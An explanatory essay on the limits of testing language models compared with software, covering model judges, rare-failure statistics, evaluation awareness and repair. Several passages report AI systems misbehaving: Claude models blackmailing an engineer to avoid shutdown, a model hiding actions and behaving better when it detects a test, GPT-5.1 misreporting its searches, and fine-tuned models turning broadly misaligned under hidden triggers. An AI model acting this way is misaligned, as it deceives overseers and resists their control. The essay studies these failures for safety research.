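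A panel's opinion may be the best available standard for judging whether a response is rude. Barr and colleagues mention the view that a human oracle can be correct by definition when correctness is a matter of human assessment. That view doesn't help when the raters disagree, or when the harm depends on facts outside the text, as with the nurse and the poisoner who ask about the same medicine.

### Language models as judges

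Evaluators can also give a language model a transcript and a description of the behaviour they are looking for, and ask whether the transcript shows it. A model judge is much cheaper than a person and can read transcripts at any hour, but it is another neural network, and there is no proof that its verdicts are right.

Carlini and colleagues used a judge of this kind. When Mythos Preview reported a vulnerability, they gave the report to another copy of the model and asked it to confirm that the bug was "real and interesting". They also compared the model's severity ratings with those of human experts on 198 reports. The experts chose the same level as the model in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%.

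The agreement is impressive, but it doesn't measure the judge's overall accuracy. The experts saw only vulnerabilities that the model had reported, so the comparison can't show how many the model wrongly dismissed. If most of the 198 reports belonged at the same level, a judge could also agree often without being good at telling levels apart. Software security is also a favourable subject, because a crash gives the judge reliable evidence. A judge deciding whether a reply is manipulative has no comparable evidence, so evaluators shouldn't assume that it would agree with experts 89% of the time.

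If a model doesn't recognise that its plan is harmful, a second copy acting as judge may well miss the harm too. Evaluators can look for such blind spots by planting transcripts they know to be bad, much as Dwarakanath and colleagues planted bugs. This only measures how often the judge catches the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to plant.

### Ten needles and ten thousand false alarms

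Even an accurate judge has trouble with rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 100,000 transcripts, and the judge flags 90% of those transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones.

1. A million transcripts contain 10 dangerous ones.
2. The judge flags 9 of them.
3. The other 999,990 transcripts are harmless, and the judge flags 1% of these, or about 10,000.
4. The judge has therefore raised about 10,009 alarms, of which 9 are real. That is fewer than one in a thousand.

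A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, to find the nine. Counting the alarms without reading them would not reveal nine extra, because chance alone would make the number of false alarms vary by about 100 from one set of a million transcripts to the next.

For half the alarms to be real, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless transcript in 110,000. To be 95% confident that a judge's false-alarm rate is that low, evaluators would have to test it on roughly 330,000 transcripts they knew to be harmless, and it would have to flag none of them.

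The cause of the judge's mistakes determines whether it helps to ask the judge three times and go with the majority.

| Procedure, for a million transcripts | Real cases flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 9 | 10,000 |
| Majority of three, if each verdict's errors are independent | 9.7 | 300 |
| Majority of three, if the judge repeats its errors | 9 | 10,000 |

Random errors mostly cancel out over repeated judgements, but a judge that mistakes a scene from a novel for a real threat will probably do so each time. A different model might not make that mistake. Real judges probably fall between the last two rows.

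The problem is much smaller when the dangerous behaviour is common. Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 attempts to get forbidden instructions from an assistant, and 100 succeed. The same judge would flag 90 of the successful attempts and 9 of the 900 failed ones, so 90 of its 99 alarms would be real. Model judges are therefore more useful for scoring deliberate attacks than for finding rare misbehaviour in ordinary use.

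An automated attack can undermine this advantage. If it keeps and builds on the attempts the judge scores as most harmful, it will also collect attempts that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. A fuzzer searching for crashes mostly avoids this problem because AddressSanitizer rarely reports a fault that isn't there.

### What software can check about an agent

People who favour testing have a good reply to much of this. AI systems increasingly work as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages, and other software can record these actions. Suppose an agent may connect only to addresses on a list. A network log can show whether it broke that rule, without anyone having to judge whether the connection was harmful. If the log is reliable and the agent makes ten forbidden connections in a million runs, checking the log will raise ten alarms.

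Developers can also build traps that work like redzones. They might leave a fake password in a file that the agent has no reason to use, and raise an alarm if anyone tries to log in with it. The trap works only if the agent doesn't recognise it as a test. For an agent that writes code, the oracle can be a unit test, a small program that runs one part of the code and compares the result with the expected one.

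Such checks could cover many of the most serious actions an agent might take, such as copying private data to a forbidden address or switching off a monitor. For these actions, the analogy with fuzzing is strong, and testers can run as many trials as they have the resources to run.

The checks become less useful when an action is sometimes acceptable. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes a file. The log can show which file it deleted and when, but whether this was tidying, a mistake or sabotage depends on what the user wanted. A ban on all deletions would be easy to check but would stop the agent from doing its job. Unit tests have a similar gap, because an agent might write code that passes the tests but gives wrong results elsewhere.

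Deception is even harder to recognise. A fact-checker may be able to show that a statement is false, but an honest mistake and a lie can produce the same sentence. The log sometimes helps. If an agent looked up a sales figure and then reported a different one, a program could detect the mismatch, though it might still be a copying error. An agent that misleads by choosing which true facts to mention would leave no such mismatch.

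A model could also have learned the wrong goal and still have given only right answers so far. For example, an assistant might have learned to please whoever checks its work, when its developers wanted it to do the work well. As long as the checkers notice every error, both goals lead to the same behaviour. A perfect oracle would correctly pass every run, because none of them contained a failure. To expose the problem, testers would need a situation where the two goals lead to different actions, such as a task with an error that no checker would notice.

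## Inputs without a boundary

Testers can't try every input to a neural network or to ordinary software. Even a program that only adds two numbers has too many possible inputs, and a video decoder accepts files of almost any length. Engineers still learn a great deal by testing such programs, so if networks are harder to test, the number of inputs can't be the reason.

### How programs sort their inputs

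The repaired copying function discards a message if the stated length *L* is greater than the amount of data that arrived. If four bytes arrive, the function copies data for values of *L* from 0 to 4 and discards the message for the other 65,531 possible values. It runs the same instructions for lengths of 5,000 and 60,000, so a tester who has tried one learns little from the other. The most useful values to test are 4 and 5, because a small mistake in the comparison would probably make the function handle one of them incorrectly.

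This shortcut can fail, as it did with FFmpeg's 65,536th slice, but in that case the special value was written in the program. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef, one value among about four billion. Random testing would almost never hit that value, but anyone who reads the code can see it, and a solver can work it out.

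File formats help in a similar way. The H.264 standard defines which files are valid video, so testers can check that a decoder decodes the valid files and safely rejects the rest.

An image classifier returns a label for any grid of pixels, even pure static, and a language model returns probabilities for any text. A network's specification can leave out inputs the network should never receive, as Cordeiro and colleagues recommend. Software engineers can't leave out such inputs, because an attacker can send them, and the Heartbleed exploit depended on a message that no honest sender would produce.

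Verifiers split networks built from ReLU neurons into cases, which are something like a program's branches. Inputs in the same case share a linear formula but can have different answers. In an ACAS Xu network, one formula can give "weak left" for some inputs and "strong left" for others, so testing one input doesn't establish the answer for the others in its case.

The inputs on which a network fails don't look unusual, either. Pei and colleagues found a self-driving network that correctly steered left for one photograph of a road, but steered right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker version. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 began using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and reports that it occurred in ordinary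 ChatGPT conversations. A tester who tried only extreme or malformed prompts could easily have missed it.

Long interactions add to the difficulty. Williams and colleagues note that an AI agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each of which may depend on files or websites outside the conversation. If each of 100 calls could return two results, there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> possible histories. Ordinary programs have histories too, and the MakerDAO bug appeared only after functions were called in a certain order. But a smart contract has a fixed list of functions to call, while an agent may read a web page that contains anything.

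### Measuring how much a test has covered

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests has run. If no test ran a line, testers know for certain that the tests could not have exposed a fault in it.

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. The code is mostly multiplications and additions that run for every input, and what the network has learned is in its weights. Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*, observe that such programs lack the control flow that traditional testing relies on. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code.

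They proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold *t*:

neuron coverage = (number of covered neurons) / (total number of neurons)

The same input that ran all the code activated less than 10% of the neurons, so tests could still improve on the new measure. Pei and colleagues then searched for images that both activated neurons earlier tests had not and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. They used the disagreement as the oracle. The search found thousands of erroneous behaviours in 15 networks, on average one per second for each network on an ordinary laptop.

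This striking result doesn't show that coverage made the search effective. *TensorFuzz* and several other projects built on coverage for networks, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines some of the finer measures that followed. One records the lowest and highest output of each neuron during training, divides that range into sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs that fall outside the range. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the accompanying search for misclassifications.

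The threshold is also a problem, because testers can truthfully report very different coverage for the same images by choosing different thresholds. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage of unmodified test images on eight networks, after scaling the outputs in each layer to run from 0 to 1. Average coverage was 86% with a threshold of 0, 23% with 0.2, 5% with 0.5 and 1% with 0.75. A threshold of 0 comes closest to the certainty of code coverage, because a ReLU neuron that is always off contributes nothing to any output. But 100 images covered about 95% of the neurons in several of the networks, so further tests could add little coverage.

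Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested whether higher coverage finds more faults. They used two standard algorithms that alter images until a network misclassifies them, and added a reward for activating neurons more evenly. This produced 2,095 test suites with varying coverage. For each combination of network, algorithm and threshold, they calculated the correlation between a suite's coverage and the share of its images that the network got wrong. The correlation was strongly positive in only 2 of the 64 combinations and negative in 33.

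Both strong correlations came from the same algorithm on the same small digit-recognition network. With the threshold set to 0, that algorithm and network gave a correlation of −0.67 instead. Averaged over the networks, the correlations were close to zero for seven of the eight combinations of algorithm and threshold.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage tends to make a test suite worse. The experiment may exaggerate this. The algorithms succeeded on 65% of images with no reward for coverage and on 35% with the largest reward, but adding any second goal to a search would often make it worse at the first. The near-zero averages are better evidence, and they suggest that a suite's neuron coverage is a very poor guide to how many misclassifications it will expose. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached a similar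 conclusion.

Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that researchers have questioned code coverage as well as neuron coverage, because code coverage may not predict how many bugs a test suite finds. But code coverage does identify lines that no test has run. No one has found a measure that identifies untested behaviour in a large network, so testers mostly fall back on counting tests.

### The rule of three

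Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it. Testers run *n* independent tests, drawn from the same mix of situations as real use, and see no failures. How large could *p* still be?

1. The chance that one test is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.
2. To get a bound with 95% confidence, we look for the value of *p* that would give a clean result only 5% of the time: (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.
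3. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a model that people use a billion times a day, it gives these bounds.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the tests can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
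| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but a million clean tests are not enough to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails 3,000 times a day. That many failures would be tolerable if each were a clumsy joke, but not if each were a set of working instructions for a nerve agent.

The derivation is not specific to neural networks. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the same argument about safety-critical software, for which the requirement can be as strict as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. They also showed that if we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then see *n* clean tests, the chance that the next *n* will all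 be clean is only (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or roughly one half.

Fuzzing has diminishing returns for a related reason. If random inputs trigger a program's four bugs once in a thousand, ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million runs, the first takes a thousand runs to find on average and the last takes a million. Each bug takes about ten times as many runs to find as the one before. *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk, 2020) reports that twice as many machines find the same bugs in about half the time, but that the number of machines must grow exponentially for the number of bugs found in a fixed time to grow linearly.

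Böhme has also worked on estimating the risk that remains when a fuzzer stops, using a statistical method that ecologists apply to undiscovered species. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs, and 20 paths through the program have each occurred exactly once. If any of the 20 inputs that took those paths had come last, it would have revealed a new path. The chance that the next input reveals a new path is therefore about 20 in a million. This estimate requires a way to decide whether two runs took the same path. Testers of a language model could count types of misbehaviour instead, but someone would first have to define those types.

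The rule of three therefore applies to both networks and software, but software engineers can add evidence from audits and proofs. People who test large networks have much less of this evidence.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only whether each test passed or failed. Researchers have tried to get more information from each test, so that they can learn about very rare failures from a modest number of tests.

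A language model usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the bad behaviour. Some queries have higher elicitation probabilities than others, even when every sampled answer looks harmless. The method measures the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and extrapolates from them to estimate the highest one in a larger set of queries.

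The extrapolation assumes a particular pattern. Write the elicitation probability as 10<sup>−*k*</sup>. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the *k* of the worst query shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in a typical hundred has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the worst in a thousand has 10<sup>−4</sup>. Then *k* has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast for the worst query in ten thousand is *k* = 2.67, or about 0.2%, and for the worst in a hundred thousand it is *k* = 1.78, or about 1.7%. (The actual method fits a line to the ten highest results rather than using two points.)

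Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Across all their settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They could check the worst-query forecasts only up to 90,000 queries, and the largest deployments in any of their experiments were about a thousand times the size of the test. A forecast for a billion queries would assume that the pattern continues well beyond the range they checked.

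The chance of at least one bad output across a whole deployment can be high even if no single query is very risky. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one is 63%.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center studied a more abstract version of the problem and compared two alternatives to ordinary sampling. With *n* samples, ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero for an event much rarer than one in *n*, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> from 10<sup>−20</sup>.

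Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for the difference. Suppose we make the inputs that trigger the event 10,000 times more likely and see 10 events in 1,000 samples. Each event counts for only 1/10,000, so the estimate is 10/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. The other method, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the network's internal numbers and uses it to estimate how often they would reach the values that produce the event. It can do this without finding an input that triggers the event.

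Wu and Hilton tested the methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers. For the events, they chose particular next words whose true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established those probabilities with more than four billion samples for each model and input distribution, then limited each method to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, and the better of two forms of activation extrapolation also clearly beat ordinary sampling.

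Wu and Hilton still see a use for activation extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if inputs that trigger the event can be found. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of any particular output is still easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. Their results don't show that the approach would work for dangerous behaviour in a large model, because such behaviour rarely consists of one word.

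Several successors appeared in 2026. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to the outputs for a single query. It samples from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then reweights the results to estimate how often the original would produce them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports weaknesses in both earlier approaches. For the rarest events, importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger and so estimates zero, while activation extrapolation tends to overestimate their probability.

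A third approach breaks a rare event into stages. Suppose testers want to know how often a model's answers exceed a very high length limit. They keep the prompts that gave the longest 10% of answers, generate variations on them, keep the top 10% again, and so on. If half the answers exceed the limit after five rounds, the estimate is 0.1<sup>5</sup> × 0.5, or 5 in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten models with published weights and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations.

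Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts behind those figures by using a second language model to turn random numbers into words, and the results varied substantially with the choice of that model. They state that the probabilities don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour. A developer could use these probabilities to compare two models under the same conditions, but not to predict how many failures will occur next month.

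### Tests that resemble use

These estimates apply only to the mix of inputs the tests came from. Suppose a model always fails on a certain kind of request, which makes up one in ten million test prompts but one in a thousand real ones. A million tests would probably find no failures, but at a billion uses a day the model would fail a million times a day.

Fuzzing avoids this problem because it is used to find bugs, not to estimate a failure rate. An input that crashes a program matters even if no honest user would send it, since an attacker might, and developers can fix the fault either way. Red-teaming can likewise find failures with prompts that nobody has ever sent. But if 10% of red-teamers' attempts succeed, that doesn't mean ordinary users will see a failure in 10% of their conversations.

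Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make tests resemble real use by building them from ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They took conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying information, and had a new model replace the earlier model's last answer. Another model graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across four releases in the GPT-5 series, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with those seen after release.

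According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation's predictions of misbehaviour rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least that factor between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the simulation could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time and the usual tests were right 54% of the time.

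For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and they expect to reduce those differences. A change in what users ask may be harder to correct for, because a more capable model attracts new uses that don't appear in old conversations.

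Even perfectly realistic tests are subject to the rule of three. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, that rate would produce 5,000 cases daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore also recommends adversarial tests and red-teaming to look for rare failures directly.

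### Models that recognise tests

Another problem with adversarial tests is that they often look like tests, and a language model may detect this, which is called evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the results can overstate how well it behaves the rest of the time.

Ordinary software can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. But someone had to write that behavior into the code, where an investigator could find it. A network could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it, and no line of code would reveal it.

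In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of training models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from the user. After this training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and further experiments showed that this belief reduced covert actions. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness caused part of the improvement.

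Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model to classify transcripts as tests or real use, and they searched its reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment and for any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it, which they call metagaming. The results below are for the alignment tests, which covered scheming and attempts to cheat on tasks.

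| Measure | Real conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 98.9% or more |
| Reasoning states that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

The first row shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but it may not consider the question while working on a task. The second row counts only cases where the model wrote down its suspicion, so it may miss others. The share of tests that the model recognises probably lies between the two, and the share in which recognition changes its behaviour may be smaller still.

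Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and testers run a million tests without seeing a failure. If the model recognised 99% of them, only 10,000 are evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000, or from 3,000 failures a day to 300,000. If it recognised all of them, the tests set no bound, and running more of the same tests would not help.

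Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same as for real conversations, and the other two measures also came within a factor of 2.6 of real use. Tests of agents are harder to disguise because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems, so another model has to simulate the responses to its tool calls. Williams and colleagues gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. A judge asked to pick the real transcript from a pair then chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time.

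These methods make tests of everyday use more realistic. They help less with situations that have never occurred, such as an agent discovering that it could copy its own weights to another computer. No past conversation contains that opportunity, so testers have to invent it, and the model is more likely to recognize an invented scenario as a test. Wu and Hilton suggest a statistical alternative for models that behave well only when tested. Testers would define a mix of inputs broad enough to give every possible real input some small probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on that mix. The estimate would have to be reliable for extremely small probabilities, and so far the closest methods have achieved this only for single words in very small models.

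## From a found failure to a repair

A test that finds a failure makes a system safer only if somebody can then fix the failure. The message that makes the copying function leak memory gives developers four things they can use to fix it.

- A location. AddressSanitizer stops the program at the out-of-bounds read, so the developer knows which line to look at.
- A cause. Working back from that line, the developer sees that nothing compares the stated length *L* with the amount of data that arrived.
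- A patch whose effects people can review. The developer adds the check in one line. A reviewer can see that every message with an honest length still goes through the same instructions as before, so honest users will notice no difference.
- A regression test. The developer keeps the message and tries it again after every later change. The tools for the programming language Go do this automatically. They shrink the failing input, save it, and run it by default from then on.

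People who warn against treating AI as software argue that a neural network offers little or none of this. They say a language model is no more software than a wedding photograph, even though computers store both, because nobody writes the network's weights. Its faults come from its training data, which nobody has read. FineWeb, a public training set, has about 11 trillion words, which would take about 85,000 years to read day and night at 250 words a minute. Nobody can trace a bad answer to its cause, so developers can only retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away, and it may return with a prompt they didn't try. In ordinary software, by contrast, careful people can find the faulty lines, and a bug stays fixed.

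### How local software bugs are

Public records of Linux repairs provide a check on the claim about ordinary software. Google's syzbot service continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 6,946 bugs that syzbot found and developers fixed. The median fix changed five lines in one file, and two thirds of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer.

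However, 10.3% of the fixes were outside the directory where the kernel crashed, and 4.2% were in a different subsystem. In one case the kernel crashed while reading the options for mounting a file system, but the mistake was in the code that combines the results from several security modules. Bugs whose cause lay elsewhere took a median of 55 days to fix, compared with 33 for the rest. The sample contains only bugs that were fixed, so it probably leaves out many of the hardest to locate.

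Fixes can also fail. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected 25,113 publicly recorded vulnerabilities with open-source patches. In 641 cases (2.6%) a patch was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug. One incomplete patch was for the XFS file system in Linux, which read a count from the disk without checking its size. Developers added a check that rejected any count above a maximum. But the program stored the count as a signed number, so it treated a count of 3 billion as roughly −1.3 billion, which passed the check. Eighteen days later a second patch declared the count unsigned.

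*An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022) cites a much higher failure rate from earlier research on four large operating systems, where at least 14.8% to 24.4% of fixes for bugs found after release were wrong. Qi and colleagues count only failures that show up as several patches under one vulnerability record, which may explain part of the difference.

Most software bugs are local, but a fixed bug can come back. When a fix fails, developers can usually find out why by reading the code. In the XFS case, the line that declares the count fully explains the failure.

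### Tracing a network's failure to its cause

A neural network has no single faulty line to correct, because a large share of its weights contribute to every answer, good or bad. Researchers can sometimes identify internal features that drive a behaviour (see the next section), but developers more often look for the cause in the network's training.

In 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the models sometimes did. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three possible causes. The safety training may have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training may have encouraged it, or the safety training may have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, while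 in the blackmail scenarios the model was acting as an agent. Adding descriptions of tools to the existing safety exercises substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were of no use for the requests in those exercises.

This is recognisably debugging, because Kutasov and colleagues proposed a cause, changed it and saw the symptom shrink. But the cause was that a large dataset lacked a certain kind of example, and they could not have found that by reading the faulty answers.

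Researchers have gone further with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o (training the finished model further) on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although none of this was in the new training data.

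Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect with other kinds of data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked how to make money quickly. The researchers argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from the text it first trains on. Training on bad car advice can then strengthen a villain, because that is an easy way to make such advice more likely, and the villain's other behaviour becomes more likely too. As evidence, they found internal features for such characters and showed that turning one up or down changed the model's behaviour.

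Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced features like these back to a million web documents from an open training set and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination. Researchers can therefore trace bad behaviour to training data to some extent, but much less precisely than programmers can trace a bug to a line of code. Confirming that those stories are responsible would require retraining the model without them, which for a large model costs far more than recompiling a program.

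### Changing the weights without knowing what else will change

Emergent misalignment makes it hard to judge a change by reviewing it beforehand. A reviewer who read all 6,000 coding examples would expect the model to write insecure code, but would find no mention of Nazis in them, and the list of changed weights is unreadable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the damage varies across questions, and that a model's internal activations before the training partly predict which answers will suffer. Such a forecast still gives much less assurance than reading an added line and seeing that it doesn't affect honest messages.

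The same lack of containment can help with repairs. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. In their tests, its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%, but that model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. They caution that other misbehaviour may be harder to reverse.

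Model editing, the closest thing a network has to a patch, looks for the weights that matter most to one fact and alters them directly. Suppose France moved its capital to Lyon. In a program that keeps capitals in a table, a developer would change one entry, and every function that looks it up would give the new answer. An edited language model may name Lyon when asked for the capital but still answer a related question as if it were Paris. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), editing methods that change the weights score below 50% on a test of whether a model's answers about related facts reflect the edit.

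Besides missing facts that should change, an edit can disturb others. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes how an edit may alter seemingly unrelated facts that the model represents similarly. Safety failures are probably harder to correct by editing than factual errors are, because a rule such as "don't blackmail anyone" has no single answer to overwrite.

Developers can also try to limit the side effects during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that penalising the internal features linked to misalignment stops working by the second pass through the data, because training bypasses the penalty. Removing a whole set of internal directions still worked after a second pass. This is encouraging, but developers need to know which directions to remove.

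### Repairs that pass the old test

A prompt that once caused a failure can serve as a regression test, but one run proves little if the model failed only once in every 1,000 tries before the repair. By the rule of three, developers would need about 3,000 answers with no failures to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Software has this problem too. Bai and colleagues found that 26.7% of the fixed kernel bugs had no input that reliably reproduced them.

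The greater worry is that a model passes the old test and still has the fault. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but when the researchers changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

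They got similar results by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the instructions told it to format its answer as Python code, the figure was 22.3%. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The repaired models could pass the standard test, but the Python format still brought the misalignment back.

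This makes Wang and colleagues' success with 120 examples harder to interpret, because their tests might have missed a trigger of this kind. However, Dubiński and colleagues repaired their models with conversations, while Wang and colleagues' best repair used secure code, which might also have stopped the Python trigger from working. Dubiński and colleagues add that repairs like theirs also reduce misbehaviour when the trigger is present, so they may still be worth doing.

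The incomplete XFS patch also left a vulnerability, but a programmer could find it by checking what values a signed number can hold. Nobody would think to ask a chatbot about fishing trips unless they knew about the recipes.

Kutasov and colleagues encountered a related problem when they tried to stop Claude blackmailing people. They first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the failing tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) after training on different data.

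| Training data | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the assistant also explains its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| A small set of conversations giving users advice on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The near-copies worked surprisingly badly until the answers included reasons. In the advice conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the data looks quite unlike the tests. There was only about one twenty-eighth as much of it as in the row above, but the model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

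Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on near-copies of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

### Ten failures and a team of automated researchers

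The strongest evidence that developers can repair networks comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure in small models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), jailbreaks and invented claims. For each failure, five agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the steps below.

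1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then proposes a training method and writes it up before seeing how well it does.
2. Another copy of Claude checks the code. It rejects any method that uses test data or copies the answers of a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor.
4. A separate program scores the result on three to five benchmarks for the failure. It also disqualifies the method if the model has become clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

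The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. This mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't do well by fixing one test and ignoring the rest.

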